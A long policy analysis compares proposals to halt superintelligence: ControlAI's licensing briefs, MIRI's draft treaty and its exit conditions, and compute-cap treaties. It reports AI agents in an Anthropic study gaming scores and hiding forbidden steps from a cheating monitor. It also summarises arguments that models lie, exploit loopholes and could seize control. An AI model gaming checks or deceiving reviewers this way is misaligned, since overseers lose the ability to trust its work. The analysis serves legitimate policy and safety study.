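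The country versions differ further. In the British one, ControlAI describes an unbounded system as one for which a robust safety case "cannot be made". A developer with no safety case might reply that someone could still write one, whereas under the general version the lack of one is enough to stop the project. In the American version, ControlAI mistakenly wrote that nobody should develop or deploy AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, permits only systems for which no such case is possible. The rest of the sentence, about keeping AI predictable and controllable, makes the intended meaning obvious, but a legislator who copied the clause into a bill would have to fix it.

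A narrow system could pass. Suppose a company builds a model that looks for cancer in medical scans, which is one of Miotti's examples. The model is trained only on scans and can only return text. The regulator asks about hacking, self-improvement and biological weapons. The company answers that the model has no connection to anything that runs programs, so it can't hack other computers or alter itself, and that its training data included no material about weapons. An inspector could confirm all this from the training data and the system's connections, without having to understand the model's weights.

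Now suppose the same company trains a chatbot on a large part of the web and lets it write and run programs. The regulator asks the same questions. The company can't point to the training data to show that the chatbot is bounded, because the data include chemistry textbooks and discussions of hacking. It can't point to the chatbot's connections either, since the ability to run programs is a selling point. It could report that testers got nothing dangerous out of the chatbot, but Miotti himself says new abilities keep turning up long after such tests.

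Miotti suggested two ways to bound a general model. In the first, a developer would guarantee that the model had never seen any chemical data and hadn't worked out chemistry from other material. Miotti would accept this as proof that the model can't discuss chemistry. The developer would also have to do the same for hacking, which would probably mean removing the model's ability to program, and couldn't let the model search the web, where it could read about chemistry. The second way is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, if researchers ever develop it far enough to rule out particular outputs. Miotti believes that people can bound general systems in principle, but in 2024 he acknowledged that nobody had done so.

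If the regulator enforced the rule literally, it would have to take almost every general-purpose model off the market, including many that are too small to need a training licence. ControlAI presumably doesn't want this, since it also proposes licences for training such models and quick approval for products based on them. The regulator might accept much weaker arguments than engineers make about bridges. If it didn't, few developers of general models could use their licences until someone learned how to bound such a model. ControlAI's rule could be either a fairly ordinary safety requirement or a halt to most general-purpose AI, depending on how the regulator reads "robust".

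A bounded system can still be dangerous. Miotti's other example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins. He is confident that it will only ever produce protein structures, but later in the same interview he warned that a more powerful system of this kind could help someone design new pathogens. Such a system would be predictable, but it might still fail the test if biological weapons are on the regulator's list. Its developer would then have to argue about who may use it, rather than rely on its narrowness.

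*Bounded AI might be viable*, a separate essay on the idea, puts more weight on limiting a system's effects. Limiting what a system can do gives people a better chance of interrupting it before an accident spreads. The essay also concedes that such systems must be capable enough for people to adopt them, and that they won't be both capable and safe by default.

### An applicant's route through the licences

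The regulator in ControlAI's brief would be a national AI safety institute. Britain and the United States opened such institutes in 2023 to study advanced AI, and ControlAI would give them legal powers. Suppose a company asks one of these institutes for permission to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company needs a training licence because the run exceeds 10^25 FLOP. To apply, it submits a detailed plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. The plan must match the promises that leading AI companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. In the American version, ControlAI dropped the reference to Seoul from this licence and asked for plans that fit the model's intended use. Both versions of the application mostly cover what the company will do if something goes wrong. The company's argument that nothing will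 go wrong is in the safety case, and ControlAI doesn't explain whether the company must submit both together.

The company also needs a data centre, which must have a compute licence if it can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. This threshold is low, since around a hundred fast AI chips would reach it. The data centre's operator must track its hardware and, like a bank, verify its customers' identities. A data centre with 100,000 such chips could finish the company's training run in about six days at full speed.

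A data centre just under the licensing limit would need about three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold for a training licence, so no single unlicensed site could quickly train a model that requires one.

Other businesses that want to build products with the model would each need an application licence. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that don't significantly upgrade the model's capabilities. A program that uses the model to summarise hospital notes would presumably qualify for automatic approval. A business that connected the model to new tools and let it work for days on its own might have to wait for a review. ControlAI leaves open what counts as a significant upgrade.

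In the American version, applicants must also declare the purpose and sector. ControlAI wants this requirement to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for one harmless use. Applications that are "substantially similar" to ones already licensed get automatic approval. A medical product would still need approval from the medical regulator.

ControlAI would not require a separate licence to release a finished model, whereas PauseAI would require a second approval for release. Under ControlAI's plan, the developer would presumably need an application licence for its own chatbot, and the rule on unbounded systems covers deployment as well as development. Even so, if a regulator learned something alarming after training, it would have to rely on the prohibitions or order a shutdown.

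The AI Safety Board could order the shutdown of any model or application, with advice from a group of scientists. In the general version of the brief, the regulator could also revoke a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and prosecute it for breaking one of the four prohibitions. ControlAI left these penalties out of the other two versions. The American regulator would have commissioners from both parties, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It could charge fees to the companies it regulates.

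One reader understood *A Narrow Path* to mean that AI companies and their computing providers would operate the kill switch, and worried that they would be slow to use it because a shutdown would cost them money. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if the regulator used it without good reason. The board's power to order a shutdown partly addresses this worry, if the company obeys quickly.

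### Where the briefs and the full plan differ

The briefs cover only part of what Miotti described in the interview. They include the licences, the thresholds and the four bans, but not the 20-year target, GUARD or the cap on each data centre.

The briefs also mention "general intelligence benchmarks" but don't make them part of any licence. In the full plan, testers would give AI systems and remote workers the same tasks. A system that did better than the workers would count as having crossed a compute threshold, however little computation its developer had used. It would also be very close to the ceiling on general intelligence, if not above it, so it isn't clear which licence it could get.

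The ban on self-improvement is broader in the briefs than in the full plan. The full plan restricts it to "found systems", the authors' term for AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. Under the briefs, AI should not improve other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" marks found systems as the most important case, but the ban also covers other systems.

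The most important omission is Phase 2, so a legislator working from a brief alone would pass a ban on superintelligence with no way to end it.

### What would have to exist before the ceiling moved

A licence under this scheme never raises the ceiling. However good its safety case, a company would be asking for permission to build something that no licence can cover. Any change would have to wait for Phase 2, and that phase can begin only once countries have prevented rogue projects and set up a stable international system. Researchers would then have to develop:

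- a science of intelligence that predicts what a system will be able to do before anyone builds it;
- a way to measure intelligence, which the authors call a metrology;
- methods for engineering AI that is safe by design.

Miotti compared the second item to the history of measuring temperature, which people once judged by dipping their hands in hot and cold water. He would start with practical questions, such as whether a model can do 80 or 90 per cent of a salesperson's job, and develop a theory from the results.

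For safe design, he referred to formal methods, which engineers use to prove that software meets a written specification and have applied to software for military helicopters and nuclear plants. He doesn't expect a complete proof for an AI system. Developers could begin by proving things about its most important parts under stated assumptions, such as a fixed amount of computing power and no internet access.

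Even all of this might not lift the ban. Miotti said the goal of Phase 2 is transformative AI and "not super intelligence". With a good measure of intelligence, regulators could set a limit a safety margin below the point at which a system becomes able to overpower people. Companies could build systems up to that limit but not beyond it. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that humanity can't afford superintelligence "until we know how to control it", which suggests that the ban could end one day. He didn't say who would decide that people had learned enough.

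His interviewer doubted that science would come first, because engineers built steam engines long before physicists could explain them, and improved them by watching them fail. Miotti answered that people can learn from an exploding factory because the rest of the world survives it. He also thinks researchers can learn a lot by measuring today's weaker systems. His point about exploding factories is convincing if superintelligence is as dangerous as he believes. Measuring weaker systems is less reassuring, because people would have to trust that what they learned still held for a much more capable one. Miotti's own example of nuclear weapons shows how hard this is. He noted that some bomb tests released far more energy than the designers had predicted, and those designers had a mature theory to work from.

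### Objections to the plan

When the authors posted *A Narrow Path* online, one reader objected to the ban on AIs improving AIs. He suspected it would prevent few additional dangers and that governments would find it either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The authors replied that the definition of found systems excludes most ordinary software. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI product of recent years are found systems.

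The definition does protect ordinary programmers. A person can still write code to optimise other handwritten code, and Miotti would even let Nvidia use AI to design chips. For AI companies, though, the ban is as strict as the critics feared. Miotti's example of a clear violation was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5, but he would allow AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5. He would leave cases in between to the courts, and these include many everyday methods, such as using one model to write or grade the training examples for another. As Miotti acknowledged, companies were already using their models to speed up their engineers in 2024, so the ban would have immediately changed how they worked.

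The ban's defenders can reply that this is its purpose. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, people might no longer be able to follow the process, and any other limit would be hard to enforce.

Another reader of the plan thought its main weakness was that better algorithms can come from anywhere, while inspectors can only watch large data centres. Miotti accepts that computation is an imperfect measure. He relies on the comparison with remote workers to catch a breakthrough that needs little hardware, and on the four prohibitions, which apply at any size. Those measures work on a company that submits its model for testing, but they would be much less effective against a group that secretly trained one on a few dozen chips, if algorithms ever became that efficient.

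A developer could also cheat by dividing a large training run between many small sites. A hundred data centres just under the licensing threshold could together perform 10^25 operations in less than two weeks, if they lost no time sending data to one another. Miotti pointed out that they would lose a lot of time, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly and the internet is much slower than the cables inside a data centre. He would rely on monitoring and sanctions to deal with any remaining cheating. This answer was reasonable in 2024, but it depends on communication between sites being slow, a problem engineers are trying to solve.

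ControlAI also assumes that regulators can be independent. A safety case is worth little if the official who reads it can't reject it, and in China regulators answer to the Communist Party, whose leaders may want the system built. Regulators in democracies may not be independent either. ControlAI would put the British regulator under the government's technology department, and would accept an American one inside the Department of Commerce if Congress preferred.

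Miotti proposes to address the problem of trust between countries through verification, with inspectors from an international agency and member countries that watch each other. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. They would find it much harder to tell whether a Chinese or American regulator had approved a weak safety case, because judging the argument might require access to a model that both the company and its government want to keep secret. The compute limits could probably work without independent regulators, but the rule on bounded systems might not.

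Miotti also cited the treaty against biological weapons as a success, while admitting that countries sometimes break it. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after it joined.

Gideon Daniel Giftson T raised a related problem in a June 2025 policy hackathon entry, which Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* summarises. He found some definitions vague and the licensing framework inequitable, and thought that countries had too little reason to sign the treaty. A hackathon entry isn't strong evidence, but Miotti's interviewer had raised much the same concern, asking why Nigeria would give up advanced AI in exchange for GUARD's discoveries if GUARD might withhold the most useful ones as too dangerous. Miotti conceded that GUARD might release some results only to member governments, in which case Nigeria's government would still receive them, though its companies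 might not.

### What ControlAI has done since

ControlAI followed the plan with a lobbying campaign. ControlAI reports in *The Direct Institutional Plan* that it has drafted bills for Britain and the United States and won public support from high-ranking politicians. The British bill is the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which the government has refused to back.

The briefs compare AI with human intelligence, but the bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. Regulators would therefore need to judge whether a system could defeat the authorities, preferably before anyone trains it, but they wouldn't need to measure its general intelligence.

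The United States has moved towards licensing by another route. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the government created "de facto licensing" for the most powerful models when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Officials were mainly worried about one model's hacking abilities. The framework they used is nominally voluntary, whereas ControlAI wants Congress to create the regulator and its licences by law.

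## MIRI's draft agreement and what would end its halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants a halt with no set length, whereas *A Narrow Path* would ban superintelligence for at least 20 years. In November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains the full text of a treaty to be led by the United States and China, with a commentary on each article. The four expect that the halt could last for decades.

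### Why MIRI wants an open-ended halt

The draft builds on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. As Scher and colleagues present it, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A model's behaviour comes from training, and people can't read most of what its weights do.
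2. So nobody can give a model a chosen goal directly, or be sure how it will act in situations unlike its training.
3. Models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks anyway. They also lie to users and exploit loopholes, although their developers try to prevent this.
4. Companies want to build AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. They may succeed before anyone solves alignment, especially if AI takes over AI research.
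5. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could take control from humanity permanently. It might kill people to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.
6. The hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems that powerful, when people can't recover from a failure.
7. A superintelligence built anywhere therefore threatens everyone, so the halt must cover every country.

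Step 3 has the best evidence, since researchers have documented this behaviour in many current models. Steps 4 and 6 are forecasts. Someone who expects alignment problems to get harder gradually, with warnings along the way, could accept the first three steps and still prefer to fix each problem as it appears. Scher and colleagues say that they offer intuitions about the difficulty of alignment rather than a full defence.

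Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the halt, so governments don't need to accept their whole argument. Nuclear regulators, for example, impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They write that many experts put the risk from AI at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Most respondents gave a lower figure.

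The 10 per cent premise makes a halt easier to justify but harder to end. If other industries guard against risks hundreds of times smaller, a consistent government would keep the halt in place until the chance of extinction was below about 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows how to measure such a small chance for a system that doesn't exist yet, and the exit conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest don't include a figure.

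### What the draft would stop

The draft limits training by the amount of computation. The H100 in this table is a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Training computation | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | About a week on 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | About two years on the same chips to reach 10^24 |
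| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | Includes any further training of models older than the agreement |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3 used 3 × 10^24, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24 |

PauseAI and ControlAI put their main thresholds at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft agreement's limit of 10^24. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25, and about 30 had done so by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the state of the art to leave a margin for better training methods.

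People could keep using existing models. Many have public weights, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The agreement would limit post-training (training done after a model's initial training) to stop developers from substantially improving old models.

A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The country where the run takes place reports it beforehand to a new Coalition Technical Body (CTB), with the code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. The inspectors check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. The article on training gives them no other standard for judging an application. The CTB can also pause a run that shows worrying abilities or behaviour until it considers the run safe.

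The draft also restricts research on better AI chips, on training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and on ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A division of the CTB would sort this research into "controlled" projects, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" ones, which nobody could fund, publish or teach. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The article doesn't mention alignment research, although the halt is supposed to allow time for it. If a new training method made models both more honest and more capable, the division would have to decide whether anyone could work on it.

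### The four suggested conditions

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the details open, but suggest that the conditions for lifting it "may include":

- a strong alignment field with a record, over years, of solving alignment problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
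- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

A treaty body could partly measure the alignment field's record by publishing a list of problems in advance and checking years later whether the solutions still worked. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, would be a good first entry because Scher and colleagues cite them as a comparatively easy problem that developers haven't solved. But researchers would be working only with the models the halt allows. If MIRI is right that the hardest problems appear only in much more powerful systems, even a perfect record wouldn't show that anyone could solve those problems.

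Consensus about methods is a narrower test than the one in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* because experts would have specific methods to examine, though still no superintelligence to try them on. Scientists have also agreed on things that were wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists eventually had to abandon the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. That mistake did little harm, but a mistaken consensus about alignment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error.

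Controls on misuse are the easiest of the four to test. Inspectors could hire hackers to try to steal a model's weights, ask experts to try to get the model's help with a biological weapon, and count AI chips. Someone would still have to decide how many successful attacks are too many.

Governments could easily confirm that a global project existed and had inspectors, but it would be harder to confirm that it was cautious. Unless the CTB made an exception, the project couldn't train anything above the limit before the halt ended, so governments would have to judge its caution from its plans and its work on small models. This condition also suggests that the first to go ahead might be a single international project, much like GUARD in *A Narrow Path*, rather than private companies resuming where they left off.

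Scher and colleagues add that leaders may also want to see progress on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. Governments already publish unemployment figures, but there is no agreed measure of whether power is too concentrated. If leaders required progress on all three before ending the halt, it could continue long after researchers had solved alignment.

### Who could raise the limit

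None of the four conditions appears in the articles on decision-making, testing, revision or duration (Articles III, XIII, XIV and XV). These articles cover who can change the rules, but not what evidence those people would need.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, oversees the CTB. The limit could change in four ways:

- Ordinary change. The CTB proposes a new threshold, which either council member can veto.
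- Emergency change. The CTB's director-general can change a threshold alone for 30 days if waiting would pose a security risk. After that, the change needs the council's approval. The drafters presumably had sudden tightening in mind, though the wording would also allow loosening.
- Exception. The CTB can allow particular activities, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, to exceed 10^24 FLOP if the director-general deems them safe. Either council member can veto this too.
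- Amendment. The council can rewrite any article if all its members agree. Other countries can only recommend changes.

The exception is the draft's closest thing to a safety-based release condition, but it depends on one official's judgement and sets no standard of evidence.

Raising the limit, even to 10^30 FLOP, wouldn't make superintelligence legal. Article I bans it "by any means", and the draft defines it as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A perfectly aligned superintelligence would presumably have that capability even if it never used it. The council would have to amend the treaty's central ban before anyone could lawfully build one.

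Scher and colleagues think the need for consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure, which is true if only one government wants to relax them. If the US and Chinese governments both wanted to, they could lift the halt immediately, without evidence of safety and over the objections of every other country. Either government could also keep the halt in place without explaining why, even if scientists met all four suggested conditions.

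Article XIII lets the CTB test new models to find out whether the thresholds need revising. The tests are mainly meant to detect progress made despite the ban, so an alarming result would be a reason to lower a threshold. A reassuring result could support raising one, but the article sets no score that would require it.

Every three years the council must hold a conference, open to all members, to review whether the agreement is achieving its purposes. The halt doesn't expire if the conference fails to renew it, and the conference can't change the agreement's text. The conference would give countries without a veto a regular chance to argue that the conditions for ending the halt had been met.

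A country can withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it can't use withdrawal to resume AI development. During that time it must surrender or disable its larger AI chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, other members could still respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force. These terms would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and either the United States or China could resist far more pressure.

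The agreement could also collapse. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it, fear of a rival would end the halt, regardless of the state of alignment research.

### The treaty published with the book

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same computation limits but distributes power differently. Its executive council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. A majority of the members voting can approve a new threshold. With the minimum attendance of ten, six votes would be enough, and neither the United States nor China could block the change alone.

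The earlier version is also more lenient with developers. If the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days to a report of a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the run counts as approved, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. In the November draft, a lack of response counts as a refusal.

The main text, including the ban on superintelligence, is much harder to amend in the earlier version because any member can block an amendment by rejecting it. The later draft gives most countries less influence over the limits and makes it easier for two of them to end the halt.

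Neither version includes a way back to AI development, and in the earlier one this was deliberate. According to its notes, agreeing on a positive vision of how AI should continue would be an extra difficult step, and people can agree to stop the race without it. The Future of Life Institute seems to have gained signatures for its 2025 statement in a similar way, by not naming a judge. The omission matters more in a treaty, which binds countries that may later disagree about whether it should end.

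### Objections and MIRI's replies

Scher and colleagues pose and answer several objections, including that a halt lasting decades is too long. They reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can shorten it later. They accept that even five years might reduce the risk substantially. Planning for a long halt makes sense under this uncertainty, but governments can only shorten it sensibly if they can tell when they have learned enough, and the draft doesn't help them do that. Scher and colleagues also admit that the agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead.

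Another objection is that governments could wait for clearer danger. In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared waiting to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce. As long as no dangerous model exists, inspectors only need to prevent large training runs. Once one exists, they also have to watch what people do with it, which is more invasive.

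Research bans are controversial, and Scher and colleagues agree that they are normally a bad idea, but they think this one is necessary because better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computation alone ineffective. In his talk, Scher called the idea "only a little crazy", pointing out that countries already forbid work on biological weapons and that American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. He also acknowledged that checking whether countries obey the ban looks hard and is one of the plan's weak points.

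The agreement could also help authoritarian governments, since it centralises AI hardware and has officials monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the current path is worse, because whoever builds an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and one to ten people could end up in control. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency. Their comparison fits poorly with the rest of their case, because nobody can use a superintelligence to rule the world unless it is aligned, and MIRI expects the first ones not to be. The comparison should therefore persuade people who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI is. People who share MIRI's fear of extinction may accept more surveillance anyway.

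### Could AI do the alignment research?

If AI could do the alignment research, a short pause might be enough. OpenAI has disbanded its team working towards this, but Anthropic still pursues the idea. Scher and colleagues concede that it might work if developers were much more careful than they are now. They worry that the first human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly, while systems good enough to solve it would already be dangerous. People would also have to trust the AIs doing the research, or control them well enough to get honest work from them.

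When they wrote this, there was little direct evidence about how good AI was at such work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), an Anthropic study from August 2026, provides some. The researchers chose ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each problem, they gave AI agents a small model to fix, of about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

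Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained the small model on one chip for about half an hour and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

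The score combined three to five tests of the same problem. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new training had closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60 to 80 out of 100 had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the test results using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root. If an agent made no progress on one test, its total was zero regardless of its other results, so it couldn't win by improving only on the easiest test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

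The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top-scoring methods also beat the original models on another test the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for wider testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the improved models did better in almost every comparison. The variety of tests was important because the improvement didn't carry over when agents optimised for just one.

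Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

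This is good evidence that AI can speed up some alignment work. It weakens the claim that such work must wait for more human researchers, and it might let a field build a record of solved problems sooner than MIRI expected. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, for three reasons.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems where people can already measure success. They contrast these with harder problems, such as supervising an AI whose work people can't check, where no test would show whether the agents had succeeded. MIRI's argument is mostly about the harder problems.

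In the main experiments, the agents were also far more capable than the models they were fixing, whereas AI researchers aligning a superintelligence would have to work on something more capable than themselves. In a preliminary experiment somewhat closer to this, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They nearly matched the released model's scores with about 2,400 training examples, though again only on the ten problems.

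The researchers also caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, and excluded those attempts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The true rate could be higher, since the researchers may have missed some cheating.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why this could be serious even if no AI is secretly working against people. To decide whether a new system is safe, researchers have to judge how well their tests predict its behaviour in the real world, and people are bad at this. AI trained to win human approval will tend to make mistakes that people don't notice, and it may also produce arguments that nobody can follow.

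Combining the results is difficult as well. Suppose five tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 10 per cent. Copies of one AI share training and weights, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of separate human teams. Bowkis and colleagues don't rule out automated alignment, but they think developers must first find ways to train AI to do reliable work that people can't easily check, and they see little progress on this so far.

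The Anthropic study also creates a problem for MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to help much with building superintelligence. A year later, agents running on a commercial model were inventing and testing training methods for days at a time. They were improving safety on small models, but a laboratory could give similar agents the goal of making AI more capable. If governments adopted the draft now, inspectors would have to monitor what existing models were working on as well as what developers were training. Scher and colleagues admit that monitoring what models work on is much harder.

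## Treaties with a compute limit or a halt triggered by evidence of danger

MIRI's draft limits training computation but does not specify what evidence would justify raising the limit. Three earlier designs also limit computation, and two of them include a condition for raising the limit. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which sets no such limit, developers continue until public testing institutes find that a model is too dangerous, which triggers a pause.

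### Miotti and Wasil's compute cap

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, published a year before *A Narrow Path*, Miotti (2023) and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that any country could join. It would set two thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, risk assessments and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody could develop, deploy, possess or use an AI system, for civilian or military purposes. MIRI later chose the same upper threshold but would let people keep using older models. Miotti and Wasil's treaty had no such exception, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale.

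Under Article VI, a new international agency would adjust both thresholds. The upper one "may be lifted" once the agency has "compelling evidence that they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence. "They" seems to mean the agency itself, which would also research how to control powerful AI. If so, the agency would be judging its own work, and a company with an excellent safety case would have no right to a higher limit.

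The draft doesn't define "compelling", and the word "may" leaves the agency free to refuse. The evidence requirement applies only to lifting the threshold, but the agency can also "adjust" it, so it could perhaps approve a tenfold increase without such evidence. Member countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, but Miotti expected the reviews to lower it as training methods improved.

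The agency wouldn't exist when the treaty took effect, because countries would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. Even after the agency lifted the ceiling, a separate ban on human-level AI and superintelligence would still apply at any size.

It is also unclear how the agency would get its evidence. Like MIRI's global project, it could study only small models unless it was exempt from the ceiling, and with an exemption it might build something dangerous during its research. According to Scholefield and colleagues, another 2023 proposal by Miotti and Wasil included a Multinational AGI Consortium that could develop models above 10^24 FLOP, so the two may have had an exemption in mind.

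The draft's definitions count only 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Under a literal reading, a very large training run could count as using almost no compute.

### A ceiling with no stated way up

Miotti and Wasil drew on the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a 2023 proposal by Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*. Scholefield and colleagues describe the treaty as allowing only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, to go above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. They list the upper limit among thresholds above which development is "unconditionally prohibited", so by their description no amount of safety evidence would entitle anyone to exceed it. The laboratory would study alignment, however, which would produce some evidence for governments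 that wanted to reconsider the limit.

Campaigners for such treaties have mostly thought about lowering the limits. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter to governments, calls for global compute thresholds "with a procedure to lower these over time" but includes no procedure for raising them.

### Aguirre's "provable safety guarantees"

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. That was more than anyone had used to train a model at the time, and would take a hundred thousand fast AI chips about four months at full speed. He also proposed limiting each finished system to 10^20 operations per second, roughly the full speed of the same hundred thousand chips.

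In *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre counts fine-tuning and data preparation toward a model's total computation, along with the main training run. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's total also includes the computation that went into the large one. A developer therefore couldn't stay under the limit by splitting the work between several models.

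An international agency would agree the limits with member countries, which would then make them law. The agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if "deemed safe and advisable (at say the level of provable safety guarantees)". The word "say" makes provable guarantees an example of a suitable standard rather than a requirement. "Advisable" adds a condition beyond safety, perhaps that the benefits are worth having. In a separate appendix on safety standards, Aguirre lists models above the ceiling as prohibited until there is an international agreement to lift it, so the agency probably couldn't raise the limits alone.

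Aguirre defines a guarantee of safety as a probability together with a reason to believe it, which is a looser standard than the mathematical proof that "provable" suggests. Airlines and nuclear operators use such figures. In his plan for legal liability, a system can count as guaranteed safe if it is provably safe or if a risk analysis finds negligible expected harm. He also hopes for formal proofs, which he says are possible now for short programs and simple properties. An agency might raise the compute limit fairly soon if it accepted a risk analysis, but might never raise it if it insisted on a proof for a whole frontier model.

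In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke suggests a way to make such a condition more definite. Countries could appoint a council of experts and give it a list of research problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, whose solutions would provide a foundation for safe AI. It is easier to agree that someone has solved a stated problem than that AI has become safe. But companies would work to satisfy the list regardless of its purpose, and could succeed while the real danger remained. Finke found no precedent among the arms-control and environmental treaties he examined, none of which has specific criteria for when it ends.

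Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would pause large training runs first and urge other countries to follow, warning that it might lift its pause if they refused. This is a sensible bargaining position, but it means the first stage could also end because of a rival's decision, without any new evidence about AI.

A fixed compute limit also restricts capabilities less as algorithms improve. Keep the Future Human cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, in about seven and a half years a developer could do with 10^27 FLOP what would take 10^30 today. Aguirre concedes that a limit on computation wouldn't be useful for very long if frontier models improved that quickly. An agency would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities at the same level, and every reduction would make more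 existing work illegal.

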